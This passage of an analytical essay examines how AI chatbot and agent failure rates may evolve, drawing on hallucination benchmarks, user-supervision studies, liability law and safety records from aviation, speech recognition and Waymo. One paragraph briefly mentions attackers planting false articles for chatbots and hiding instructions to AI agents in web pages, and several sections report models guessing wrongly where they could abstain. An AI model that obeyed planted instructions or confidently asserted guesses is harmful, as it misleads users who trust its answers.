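| 0.75 | 3 | 70 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 70 | −140 |

The idea is old. Indian entrance exams and earlier versions of the American SAT penalised wrong answers, and *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) cites a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between making errors and rejecting doubtful cases. Kalai and colleagues add that the threshold should be explicit and apply on the main benchmarks. They argue that a separate hallucination test would do little if every other test still rewarded guessing. With an explicit threshold, a single model could also do best at every level of t by abstaining more as t rises.

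Models that can abstain sometimes decline questions they could have answered. In a 50-question test, *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) found that instructions to abstain without good evidence cut GPT-4o's hallucinations to zero but led to a 10% rate of needless abstention. With so few questions, the true hallucination rate could easily have been several percent, and GPT-4o is an old model. Confidence thresholds also work only if a model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones, which was barely true of the most accurate agent in Princeton's data.

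Companies might have a commercial reason to favour guessing even if every benchmark penalised it. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits stopped declining questions within a year, although more of their answers were false. Their makers may have decided that users dislike refusals more than occasional errors.

### How often current models guess

These ideas can be checked on current models with Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of 3,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Models answer from memory, and another language model grades the answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues, who designed the original version, agree in *AA-Omniscience* (2025) that most benchmarks reward guessing. Their main score subtracts the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer and a confidence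 threshold of 50%.

The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + abstentions)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. To get wrong answers per hundred questions, we multiply the rate by the number of questions per hundred that the model didn't answer correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, answers 58% correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%, so it gives about 5 wrong answers per hundred questions (0.11 × 42).

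The table does this for four models, using the benchmark's results page and Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Missing figures are calculated from the others. The last three columns apply the penalties that Kalai and colleagues suggest, and can be off by a few points because they use rounded counts.

| Model | Right per 100 | Wrong per 100 | Hallucination rate | Score, penalty 1 | Score, penalty 3 | Score, penalty 9 |
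|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 57% | 67 | 43 | −29 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 50% | 48 | 14 | −88 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 11% | 53 | 43 | 13 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 4% | 46 | 42 | 30 |

Claude Fable 5.2 is the most accurate model on the benchmark, but its hallucination rate, the share of questions it doesn't answer correctly where it guesses wrong instead of abstaining, is more than half. Gemini 4 Argon mostly abstains on such questions. Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Opus 5.5 but gives fewer wrong answers, because it answers more questions correctly. A news story that compared only hallucination rates would rank Opus above Fable, which is the wrong order for most users.

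Which model is best depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Fable gives 31 more right answers per hundred questions than Argon and 10 more wrong ones, so it is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about three times as much harm as a right answer does good. That condition may well hold for a pub quiz but not for a drug dose. These scores don't show how the models would behave if the instructions included a 9-point penalty for each wrong answer, and Fable might abstain much more in that case.

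Results on the benchmark's original version show how much developers can reduce a model's error rate without adding to its knowledge. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview answered 54% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%, or about 40 wrong answers per hundred questions. By September 2026, Gemini 4 Argon answered slightly fewer correctly (50%) but gave only about 8 wrong answers per hundred, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly but gave about 19 wrong answers per hundred, and its overall score was only a point higher than Argon's.

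Anthropic's models moved slightly in the other direction. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of the questions correctly, up from 65.4% for Fable 5. But it guessed more, so its wrong answers rose from about 22 to 24 per hundred questions and its overall score stayed level. A new model can therefore have more knowledge than the previous one and still give users more wrong answers.

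Google's large improvement supports the claim that most guessing is avoidable, but it is less clear whether it supports the paper's explanation. Most benchmarks still rewarded guessing during this period, and AA-Omniscience is the kind of specialised test that Kalai and colleagues thought would not be enough. However, Artificial Analysis does something close to what the paper recommends by including the test in its Intelligence Index, a widely used overall ranking, where lower hallucination helped to raise Argon's position.

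The index also shows how hard it is to design a good penalty. In the current version, accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the total and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. Suppose Fable 5.2 replaced one abstention in every hundred questions with a right answer. Its accuracy would rise from 79% to 80%, but its hallucination rate would rise from 57% to 60%, because the same 12 wrong answers would be divided by the 20 questions it didn't get right instead of 21. Its index score would fall slightly, despite one more right answer and no more wrong ones. The simpler score, right answers minus wrong ones, doesn't have this flaw.

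### Which errors set a floor?

If only false statements count as failures, Argon's 2% rate suggests the floor is already low, even on hard questions. If unanswered questions count too, its failure rate is 52%, compared with 21% for Fable 5.2. Better models and searches can lower both figures, but some failures have little to do with how much a model knows.

Ambiguous requests set a floor on the error rate of any product that has to answer at once. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobile phones. Suppose 10% of requests have two possible meanings, and 70% of users intend the more common one. Even a perfect model that always chose the common meaning would fail on 3% of all requests. Asking users what they meant would avoid these failures but interrupt one request in ten. Information about the user, such as earlier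 conversations, could also lower the floor, though some people don't know exactly what they want until they see an answer.

Facts that change after training set a high floor on errors for a model that works only from memory, since training can't include next month's prices. The floor is much lower for a model that can search, but some errors remain because a shop may change a price a minute after the model reads it, or a government office may leave an old rule on its website for weeks. This floor depends on how quickly other people publish corrections, which model developers can't control.

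Some tasks are impossible or impractical for any computer, such as decrypting a well-encrypted message without the key. A model can still avoid making a false statement by saying that it can't do the task.

Mistakes in a test's answer key set a floor on the measured failure rate but do no harm to users. If 2% of the answers in the key are wrong, a model whose true failure rate falls from 10% to 1% will appear to fall from about 12% to 3%, so a tenfold improvement will look like a fourfold one. Graders cause the same problem when they mark right answers as wrong.

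This kind of error may already affect the best scores. Gemini 4 Argon's wrong answers fell from about 8 per hundred on the original AA-Omniscience to 2 on version 1.1. Artificial Analysis corrected ambiguous or erroneous questions for the new version, and those corrections could explain part of the drop. But the company also removed easy questions and added new ones, and it warns against comparing scores across the two versions.

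Contested questions also limit measurement, because graders disagree about what a good answer is. If graders split evenly on 5% of questions, a model will fail about 2.5% of the test whichever side it takes on them. It could describe both positions instead, but some graders would call that evasive. A more capable model can't remove this disagreement. Auditors can report these questions separately, so that a change in graders' opinions doesn't look like a change in the product.

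Deliberate manipulation causes failures, but it doesn't set a fixed floor for the error rate. Attackers can publish false articles for chatbots to find, or hide instructions to AI agents in web pages. Better defences can reduce the damage, but attackers can develop new methods, or try harder as agents gain access to more money. The failure rate from manipulation could therefore rise again after years of decline.

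## Can models improve while users meet as many failures as before?

Suppose that 90% of the tasks people give an assistant are easy and fail 2% of the time, while the other 10% are hard and fail 30% of the time. The overall failure rate is

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

A new model halves both rates, to 1% and 15%. Users notice that it copes better with hard tasks and give it more of them, until half of all tasks are hard. The overall rate is now

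0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 15% = 8%

The model got better at everything and would score higher on any fixed test, yet its failure rate in use rose by two-thirds. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. With the old task mix, the rate would have fallen to 2.4%. With the improved model, the rate exceeds the original 4.8% once hard tasks make up more than about 27% of use.

These users are not worse off. Out of every hundred tasks, the old model completed seven hard ones, and the new model completes 42 or 43. The users meet more failures because they attempt more hard tasks.

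A shift toward hard tasks can't offset improvement forever if those tasks get no harder. After three halvings, hard tasks fail 3.75% of the time, so the overall rate would be below 4.8% even if every task were hard. For the failure rate users meet to stay flat for twenty years, people would have to keep bringing tasks harder than any they bring now. In the extreme case, tasks lengthen in proportion to the agent's horizon. Under Ord's constant-hazard formula, an agent given tasks one-tenth as long as its 50% horizon fails 6.7% of the time, whether that horizon is an hour or a year.

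### Do people hand over harder tasks?

Users of coding agents are giving them longer tasks. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied requests to Codex, an OpenAI agent first designed for software development. They used a model to estimate how long requests from a 0.1% sample of personal accounts would take an experienced person. The share of users who sent at least one request estimated at an hour or more rose from 35.4% in December 2025 to 70.2% by May 2026. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%.

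Some of this increase could come from people sending more requests, which gives each person more chances to send a long one. But if all users were alike, it would take nearly three times as many requests of the same kind to explain the one-hour figures and about fourteen times as many to explain the eight-hour figures. The mix of requests therefore probably shifted towards long tasks too. It's less clear what this means for most consumers, because fewer than 1% of active personal users had used Codex in the previous 28 days.

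As in METR's tests, longer tasks also fail more often in real use, Anthropic reported in January 2026.

Models can still improve faster than the tasks get harder. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. The estimated price that the average session's work would fetch on a freelance marketplace rose by 27%, and success rates also rose in sessions that produced code. But a model judged success from the transcripts, so a program with a hidden fault could count as one.

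The evidence from ordinary chat is mixed. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that experienced users attempted higher-value tasks and got successful answers more often. But across all users, the average conversation involved slightly lower-wage work than before, because people were using Claude for a wider range of tasks.

Even if their tasks get no harder, people may meet more failures because they use the product more. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than they did at first.

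The overall failure rate also depends on who uses the model. In the Claude Code data, about 23% of sessions by novices did not achieve even partial success, compared with 8% or 9% for people with at least an intermediate grasp of the task. If novices went from a tenth of these sessions to half, the overall rate would rise from about 10% to 16% with no change in the model. A shift towards languages that chatbots handle less well could have a similar effect. More than half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English.

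New features also bring new kinds of requests. After OpenAI released a new image model in April 2026, requests involving images and other media grew to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*. A fixed test written before such a feature existed would not include the feature's failures.

### Rarer errors and less checking

An error does less harm if the user catches it. In the invented shopping log, customers caught 450 of the 500 wrong items before paying. The share of errors that get past the user is

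failure rate × (1 − share of failures caught)

If an assistant fails 10% of the time and its user catches 80% of the failures, 2% of tasks end in an unnoticed error. If a better model fails only 4% of the time, but the user relaxes and catches only half of the failures, 2% of tasks still end in an unnoticed error.

Psychologists studied this relaxation, which they call automation complacency, long before chatbots. *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes work by Skitka and colleagues in which people with very reliable but imperfect automated aids did worse than people with no aid.

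Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested how well people supervise a modern coding agent. Each of 36 participants completed six short programming tasks with it. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, visibly failed automatic checks on two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect on the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

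Participants fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 79% of the cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence in the result at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did, with beginners fixing 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%.

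A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden defect came right after a visible failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. These samples are small, and across the whole experiment people did no better after a visible failure than before one. If the effect is real, users of a product that rarely fails will be less careful most of the time.

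*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) found a similar pattern in a survey of 380 students. Those who had met several invented case citations rated how often they checked AI answers by hand at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had never met one. Students who check more also find more fakes, so the survey can't show which came first.

The errors that remain may also be harder to spot. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts caught 55% of the four-point errors but only 29% of the two-point errors. If better models eliminate the large errors first, people will catch a smaller share of the rest. Some respondents in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) said they checked an answer when something in it looked suspicious, which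 doesn't help with errors that look normal.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

Complacency can offset only so much progress, because users can't miss more errors than the model makes. Participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' study missed 61% of the hidden defects. If they had stopped checking altogether, they would have missed 100%, about 1.6 times as many. Halving the agent's errors would more than make up for that. Complacency is a greater danger where people now catch nearly every error. If a pharmacist who catches 99% of an assistant's dosage errors stops checking, a hundred times as many will reach patients.

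### What companies do with a better model

A company can use a better model to make its product more reliable, or to make it cheaper, faster or more independent. Suppose an agent's 50% horizon grows from four to 40 hours, and Ord's formula holds.

| What the company does | Typical task | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the old model | 30 minutes | 8.3% |
| Uses the new model for the same tasks | 30 minutes | 0.9% |
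| Uses it for somewhat longer tasks | 90 minutes | 2.6% |
| Uses it for much longer tasks | 5 hours | 8.3% |
| Uses a cheaper, faster model that matches the old one | 30 minutes | 8.3% |

Only the second option turns all the progress into reliability. The last option becomes more tempting, especially for free products, as the cost per answer falls.

Product design also determines how often a person gets a chance to correct the model. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) compares blog posts written in chat and in its office agent Cowork with those written in Claude Code. The median chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session had one human prompt. Some of the gap reflects differences in users and models, but among sessions using the same model family, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher on a five-point autonomy scale.

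Companies may lose customers by adding checks. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites research by Buçinca and colleagues on interfaces that make people think before they accept an AI's answer. These interfaces reduced over-reliance, but users liked them less than interfaces that allowed quick action.

Competition pushes companies towards reliability when customers notice failures and can easily switch. But customers seldom notice rare failures. Suppose two assistants book trips, one failing at 1% of bookings and the other at 0.1%. Among people who make 50 bookings a year, 61% of the first assistant's customers and 95% of the second's would have no failures that year. The first assistant fails ten times as often, but most of its customers would have no reason to leave, while they would see its price and speed every time they used it.

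Customers may also react more to minor failures than to harmful ones. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which people judged a system less accurate when it failed at an easy task than when it failed at a hard one. A company could therefore gain more goodwill by fixing mistakes in counting the letters in a word than by fixing an obscure error about pension tax, even though the tax error costs its users far more.

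### Who pays when AI is wrong

Companies have more reason to prevent failures if they have to pay for them, as Air Canada had to. In 2022 its chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-price ticket to travel after his grandmother's death and claim the bereavement discount later. Air Canada's policy did not allow this, and the airline refused him a refund. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him, and ordered it to pay him about 800 Canadian dollars.

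The ruling held the company that used the chatbot responsible for what the chatbot said. But the sum was trivial for an airline, and Moffatt spent more than a year getting it. Few people would pursue a claim like that, so most mistakes of this size will cost companies nothing unless regulators act or many customers sue together.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets product liability rules that cover software and apply to products put on the market after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected this date from 9 December. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. Companies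 can't use their terms of service to escape this liability.

The directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of private data. It would not compensate someone who lost only money, such as the price of the wrong jacket or the £17,500 that bad pension advice could have cost. People can still try to recover such losses under national contract law, but a contract may leave the customer to bear them. JPMorgan, for example, makes customers bear the losses from its AI agent, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

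Consumer AI could therefore become safer in Europe in the ways the directive covers while its less harmful mistakes stay common. Even for injuries, courts will have to decide when bad advice makes a chatbot defective. Under the directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, a standard that could become stricter as products improve. But a court can reduce the compensation if the user was also at fault, perhaps for ignoring a warning to check the answer.

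Lawmakers may change these incentives several times before 2046. The European Commission proposed separate liability rules for AI in 2022 and withdrew them in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new liability law in October 2026, while a leading centre-right member argued that the EU already had enough rules. A recent package of amendments had also delayed a core part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI.

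### Why users may meet fewer failures anyway

Many everyday requests will not get harder. The June Economic Index found that people asked Claude for recipes 2.3 times as often at 6 p.m. as on average, and that explanations and recommendations made up nearly half of what Claude produced in personal conversations. Someone who wants a recipe for dinner in 2046 will probably ask for much the same thing as today. Having an agent order the ingredients would add new ways to fail, but the order may be the same every week. Once people use a product mostly for stable tasks like these, better models should lower its in-use failure rate.

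Users also tend to give up on things that don't work. When Claude Code sessions ran into trouble, novices abandoned 19% of them without producing any code, while other users abandoned 5% to 7%. If people stop asking for the tasks that fail, the in-use failure rate falls even if the model stays the same. But that drop is little evidence of a better model, and the people who gave up still don't have what they wanted.

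Users who stay often give agents less freedom than the agents could handle. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code's median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months, while the longest stretches nearly doubled, from under 25 minutes to over 45. Better models did lead to fewer failures on difficult work among Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times people had to step in fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

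As users gain experience with Claude Code, they seem to switch from approving every step to watching for trouble. People with about 750 sessions let it act without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users.

The evidence so far suggests that the in-use failure rate is likely to fall for familiar questions, where the mix of tasks is fairly stable. The rate for agents is harder to predict because people are still discovering what to use them for, and companies keep giving them more to do.

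Designers can also plan for the failures that remain. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a personal agent took a thousand actions a day in the same mix, its owner would have to approve about eight of them and could undo most mistakes among the rest. A shopping or travel agent would probably need more approvals, because nearly half of the sampled actions were software work.

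People also have to stay alert when they give those approvals. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) suggests planting known errors among cases that reviewers have already verified, much as trainers simulate emergencies for nuclear reactor operators. A bank could use this method to check whether its staff still catch an AI system's mistakes after months without a real one. It would also have to count false alarms, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every error.

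## What do aviation, speech recognition and self-driving cars show about failure rates over time?

ChatGPT is four years old, so nobody has a twenty-year record of how often chatbots fail. Some older technologies have records that long, and forecasters can use them as a base rate, which is how often something has happened in comparable past cases. A convenient way to compare them is the halving time, the number of years a failure rate takes to fall by half:

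halving time = years × ln 2 / ln(rate at the start / rate at the end)

A halving time of ten years means a fourfold drop in twenty years and an eightfold drop in thirty.

### Flying and driving

Aviation has one of the best records. Arnold Barnett of MIT and his former student Jan Reig Torra measured deaths per passenger boarding rather than per mile or hour of flight (Fortune, 2025). New Mobility News' *MIT* (2024) lists their worldwide results.

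| Period | Boardings per death | Improvement on the previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 350,000 | |
| 1978–1987 | 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–1997 | 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–2017 | 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–2022 | 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

Flying became about 39 times safer over this time, according to MIT News. The midpoints of the first and last periods are 47.5 years apart, so the risk halved about every nine years on average. The pace hardly slowed, even though each halving meant preventing rarer and stranger accidents than the one before.

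Barnett mainly credits technical advances such as collision avoidance. These advances reached every airline partly because investigators and regulators acted on accidents. In 1986, for example, an airliner and a small plane collided over Cerritos, California, killing 82 people. Congress then required collision-avoidance systems on large airliners, and US airlines had to install them by the end of 1993. Errors in consumer AI are harder to act on than plane crashes, because a user may never notice a wrong answer and engineers can seldom trace it to a part they can replace.

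Airlines have made much less progress on delays, a more ordinary kind of failure. About a fifth of US domestic flights arrived at least 15 minutes late in the late 1980s, and about a fifth still do, according to the US Department of Transportation. Airlines could have scheduled longer gaps between flights, but that would have cost money. Most failures of consumer AI are more like a late flight than a crash, so forecasts based on aviation's safety record may be too optimistic.

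Driving has also become safer, but much more slowly. In 1966 the United States had about 5.5 road deaths per 100 million miles. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) gives a current rate of about 1.25 (one death per 80 million miles). On average, the rate has halved about every 28 years, which is three times as long as in aviation. It also rose for a while, from about 1.1 in 2014 to about 1.4 in 2021.

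One reason for the difference is that safety improvements take a long time to reach every driver. Cars stay on the road for well over a decade, and no regulator can retrain 200 million drivers. AI companies can spread improvements faster than even airlines can, because they can give every user a new model overnight.

### Two decades of one speech test

Speech recognition is the closest long precedent for consumer AI. It is software that learns from examples, the public uses it every day, and researchers have run the same test on it for more than twenty years. They measure the word error rate:

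word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken

The test uses phone calls from a collection called Switchboard, in which pairs of strangers discuss a set topic. NIST chose the test recordings in 2000. *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) gives the early history, and later papers continue it.

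| Year | Word error rate | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% (on earlier Switchboard recordings) | IBM |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University |
| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Microsoft |
| 2021 | 4.3% | IBM |

From 2000 to 2021, the error rate in speech recognition took just under ten years to halve. The halving time was about 12 years up to 2015 and about 7 years after that, as neural networks and more training data improved the systems. A forecast that extended the trend of the early 2000s would have been too pessimistic.

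Saon and colleagues at IBM predicted that systems would match human accuracy within a decade. Microsoft announced only 17 months later that its system had done so, partly because it had remeasured human accuracy. IBM had used an old estimate that people get 4% of the words wrong, which Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, could trace only to a "personal communication". They sent the recordings to professional transcribers, who got 5.9% wrong, compared with 5.8% for Microsoft's system. Even the 2021 record would not have matched the old 4% estimate.

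The record also depended on errors in the test. For *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022), Faria, Janin and colleagues hired a linguist to correct the official transcripts and fixed flaws in the scoring rules. The measured error rate of IBM's 2021 system fell from 4.3% to 2.3% with no change in its output, so nearly half of its apparent errors had come from the test. Under the new rules, the best human transcription service had an error rate of 4.3%, well above that of IBM's system.

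The test was also easier than it looked. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017) points out that 36 of the 40 test speakers also appear in the training data. It calls human-level accuracy "a distant dream" on CallHome, a companion test of calls between friends and relatives. About four years later, *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition* (Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury, 2021) reported a 6.8% error rate on CallHome, equal to that of the best of three human transcribers in an earlier IBM study. The same system had a 9.0% error rate on another set of phone calls.

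### Accents, noise and children

Speech recognition systems that did very well on standard tests still did badly for many people. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues in which five commercial systems had an average word error rate of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine newer models, all of which had error rates between 1.5% and 3.5% on a standard test of clean, read speech. When Americans from different ethnic groups read the same sentences aloud, the most accurate model had an error rate of 2.8% for white speakers and 8.5% for Black speakers. The two studies used different recordings, so their figures are only roughly comparable. Error rates appear to have fallen a great deal for both groups, but the ratio of Black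 speakers' error rate to white speakers' appears to have grown from about two to about three.

A newer and larger model can also be worse for some users. Ginjala and colleagues tested three sizes of OpenAI's Whisper on Indian-accented English. The error rate fell from 17.6% for the small model to 13.2% for the medium one, but rose to 19.0% for the large one, even though the large model was the most accurate of the three overall. Half of the large model's errors were added words, and it sometimes repeated a phrase many times.

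Adding background noise as loud as the speech raised the best model's error rate only from 4.7% to 7.4%. Blanking out 30% of the audio raised it to 34%.

Speech recognition makes more errors with children than with adults. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) reports error rates of 12% for adults and 18% for children aged three to five in the same set of recordings. *Transcribing Children's Speech* (2026) tested several models on Dutch children. Error rates were between 5% and 24% in nearly noise-free recordings, but between 70% and 111% in noisy recordings that also contained more reading mistakes. A rate can exceed 100% because words the model adds count as errors.

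Better speech recognition didn't make voice assistants reliable either. Its error rate had fallen more than fourfold in two decades, and Hannun (2021), in *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030*, argues that recognition was no longer what held assistants back. By then an assistant could usually transcribe a request correctly but often couldn't work out what to do with it, so users still met plenty of failures.

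### Waymo and human drivers

Self-driving cars have a shorter record but a much better comparison with people. Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to Waymo. They were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 for Waymo and 0.21 for human drivers.

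Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with NHTSA, the US road safety agency. It calculates the human rate from police records and mileage in the same areas, leaving out freeways. It raises the human rate to include the estimated 32% of injury crashes that police never hear about, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would still be 74% lower.

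IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent study from a research institute funded by American insurers, supports the main finding. It covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Researchers read the crash reports and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo had 68% fewer of these than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little.

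Critics interviewed by Zipper point out that Waymo's cars had mostly driven on streets with speed limits of 35 miles per hour or less. In California they drive about half their miles empty, so there are fewer people to injure. Remote staff also help the cars in difficult situations, and outsiders don't know how often. These are good reasons not to apply the 82% reduction to all driving. But empty cars can't explain most of the reduction, because crashes in which an airbag went off also fell by 82%.

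Deaths are too rare to compare yet. At the time of Zipper's article, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes in 127 million miles, without being directly responsible for either. At the average rate for American drivers, there would have been about 1.6 deaths over that distance, and the difference is too small to show which is safer. Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that a clear comparison would take about 2 billion miles.

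Some of Waymo's remaining crashes may be beyond its control. Its cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than human drivers would have had, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, 88 out of about 183. In many of them, another driver presumably ran into the Waymo. If so, better software could prevent only some of them while people drive most of the other cars.

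This success came much later than many companies promised. In 2016 Ford said it would have fully driverless cars in a ride service by 2021. In 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the next year. IIHS notes that no car can yet drive itself under all conditions.

Waymo succeeded by starting with a much smaller task. It launched in one city and added others over several years. Its cars use pre-mapped urban roads (Quartz, 2026), and none of the cities in its safety data gets much snow. It didn't get approval to drive on freeways around San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles until November 2025, according to Gizmodo. Chatbot companies instead released products that accept almost any request, and then tried to make them reliable. It would be more like Waymo's approach to release a chatbot that answers only questions about British pensions, after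 testing it on thousands of them.

### Does more use make a product more reliable?

Engineers have a standard model of how products improve with use. In the 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, plotted the failure rates of several machines against their total hours of operation. On logarithmic scales, the points fell close to straight lines. In the 1970s Larry Crow, at a US Army analysis centre called AMSAA, added a statistical model that lets engineers calculate margins of error. Their formula is

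failures so far / hours so far = K × T^(−α)

T is the total hours of use, K sets the starting level, and α is how quickly the product improves. If α is 0, the product doesn't improve. The current failure rate is this average multiplied by 1 − α. For an improving product, the current rate is lower than the average because the average includes the early failures.

Suppose a new assistant fails 50 times in its first 1,000 hours, and its developers fix the causes of failure quickly enough to give an α of 0.4.

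| Total hours of use | Failures so far | Average so far | Current rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | one every 20 hours | one every 33 hours |
| 10,000 | 199 | one every 50 hours | one every 84 hours |
| 100,000 | 792 | one every 126 hours | one every 210 hours |

Every tenfold increase in total use cuts the failure rate by 60%, so the rate halves when total use reaches 5.7 times its earlier level. If people used the assistant for the same number of hours each year, the failure rate would fall to half its end-of-first-year level by about year 6, but would not halve again until year 32. The failure rate halves at regular intervals only if total use grows exponentially. If total use grew by 26% a year, or a hundredfold in twenty years, the failure rate would halve every seven or eight years.

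The formula assumes that engineers keep improving the same product and that their fixes last. Consumer AI often breaks this assumption because companies replace the model every few months. The new model has different weights, so it may bring back old failures or add new ones, as the large version of Whisper did for Indian accents. If the assistant in the example lost all its fixes every 10,000 hours, it would keep averaging one failure every 50 hours. Developers do carry a lot over, including tests, training data and the software around the model. A new model is therefore partly a new product and partly an improved one, and nobody knows the proportions well enough to choose an α for the next 25 years.

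Aviation has had the same problem. Boeing 737s had been flying since the 1960s, but new flight-control software on the 737 Max contributed to two crashes in 2018 and 2019 that killed 346 people. Koopman wants robotaxi companies to "reset the odometer" on their safety data after every major software update. But Waymo's cars drove only about 50 million miles between March and June 2026. At that pace, they would take more than eight years to go from 271 million miles to Koopman's 2 billion, and the software will change many times before then.

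This is less of a problem for chatbots. In a product with a billion uses a day, a failure that occurs once in a million uses would happen a thousand times a day, so a new model gets enough use within hours. But those thousand failures are hard to find among a billion conversations.

Waymo's figures don't follow the formula. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who work with the company, found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over the first 7.14 million miles, up to October 2023. Total mileage has since grown 38-fold. With an α of 0.4, the average should have fallen to about 0.1, but it rose to 0.67. The first figure is based on only about three crashes, so it could easily have been too low by chance. Waymo also moved into more dangerous areas, which changed its task mix. The human rate used for comparison rose from 2.80 to 3.77, partly because Waymo changed its methods.

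Comparing Waymo with human drivers removes much of this effect but also shows little improvement. According to Waymo, its injury crash rate was 85% below the human rate in 2023 and 82% below after 170 million miles. It is still 82% below. The cars became much safer than human drivers before they carried the public on a large scale. Since then, Waymo seems to have used its progress mostly to drive in more places at about the same level of safety.

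### How strong is the base rate?

The last column of this table shows what a 5% failure rate would become after 25 years if it fell as fast as the rate in each record.

| Measure | Start | End | Halving time | A 5% failure rate after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
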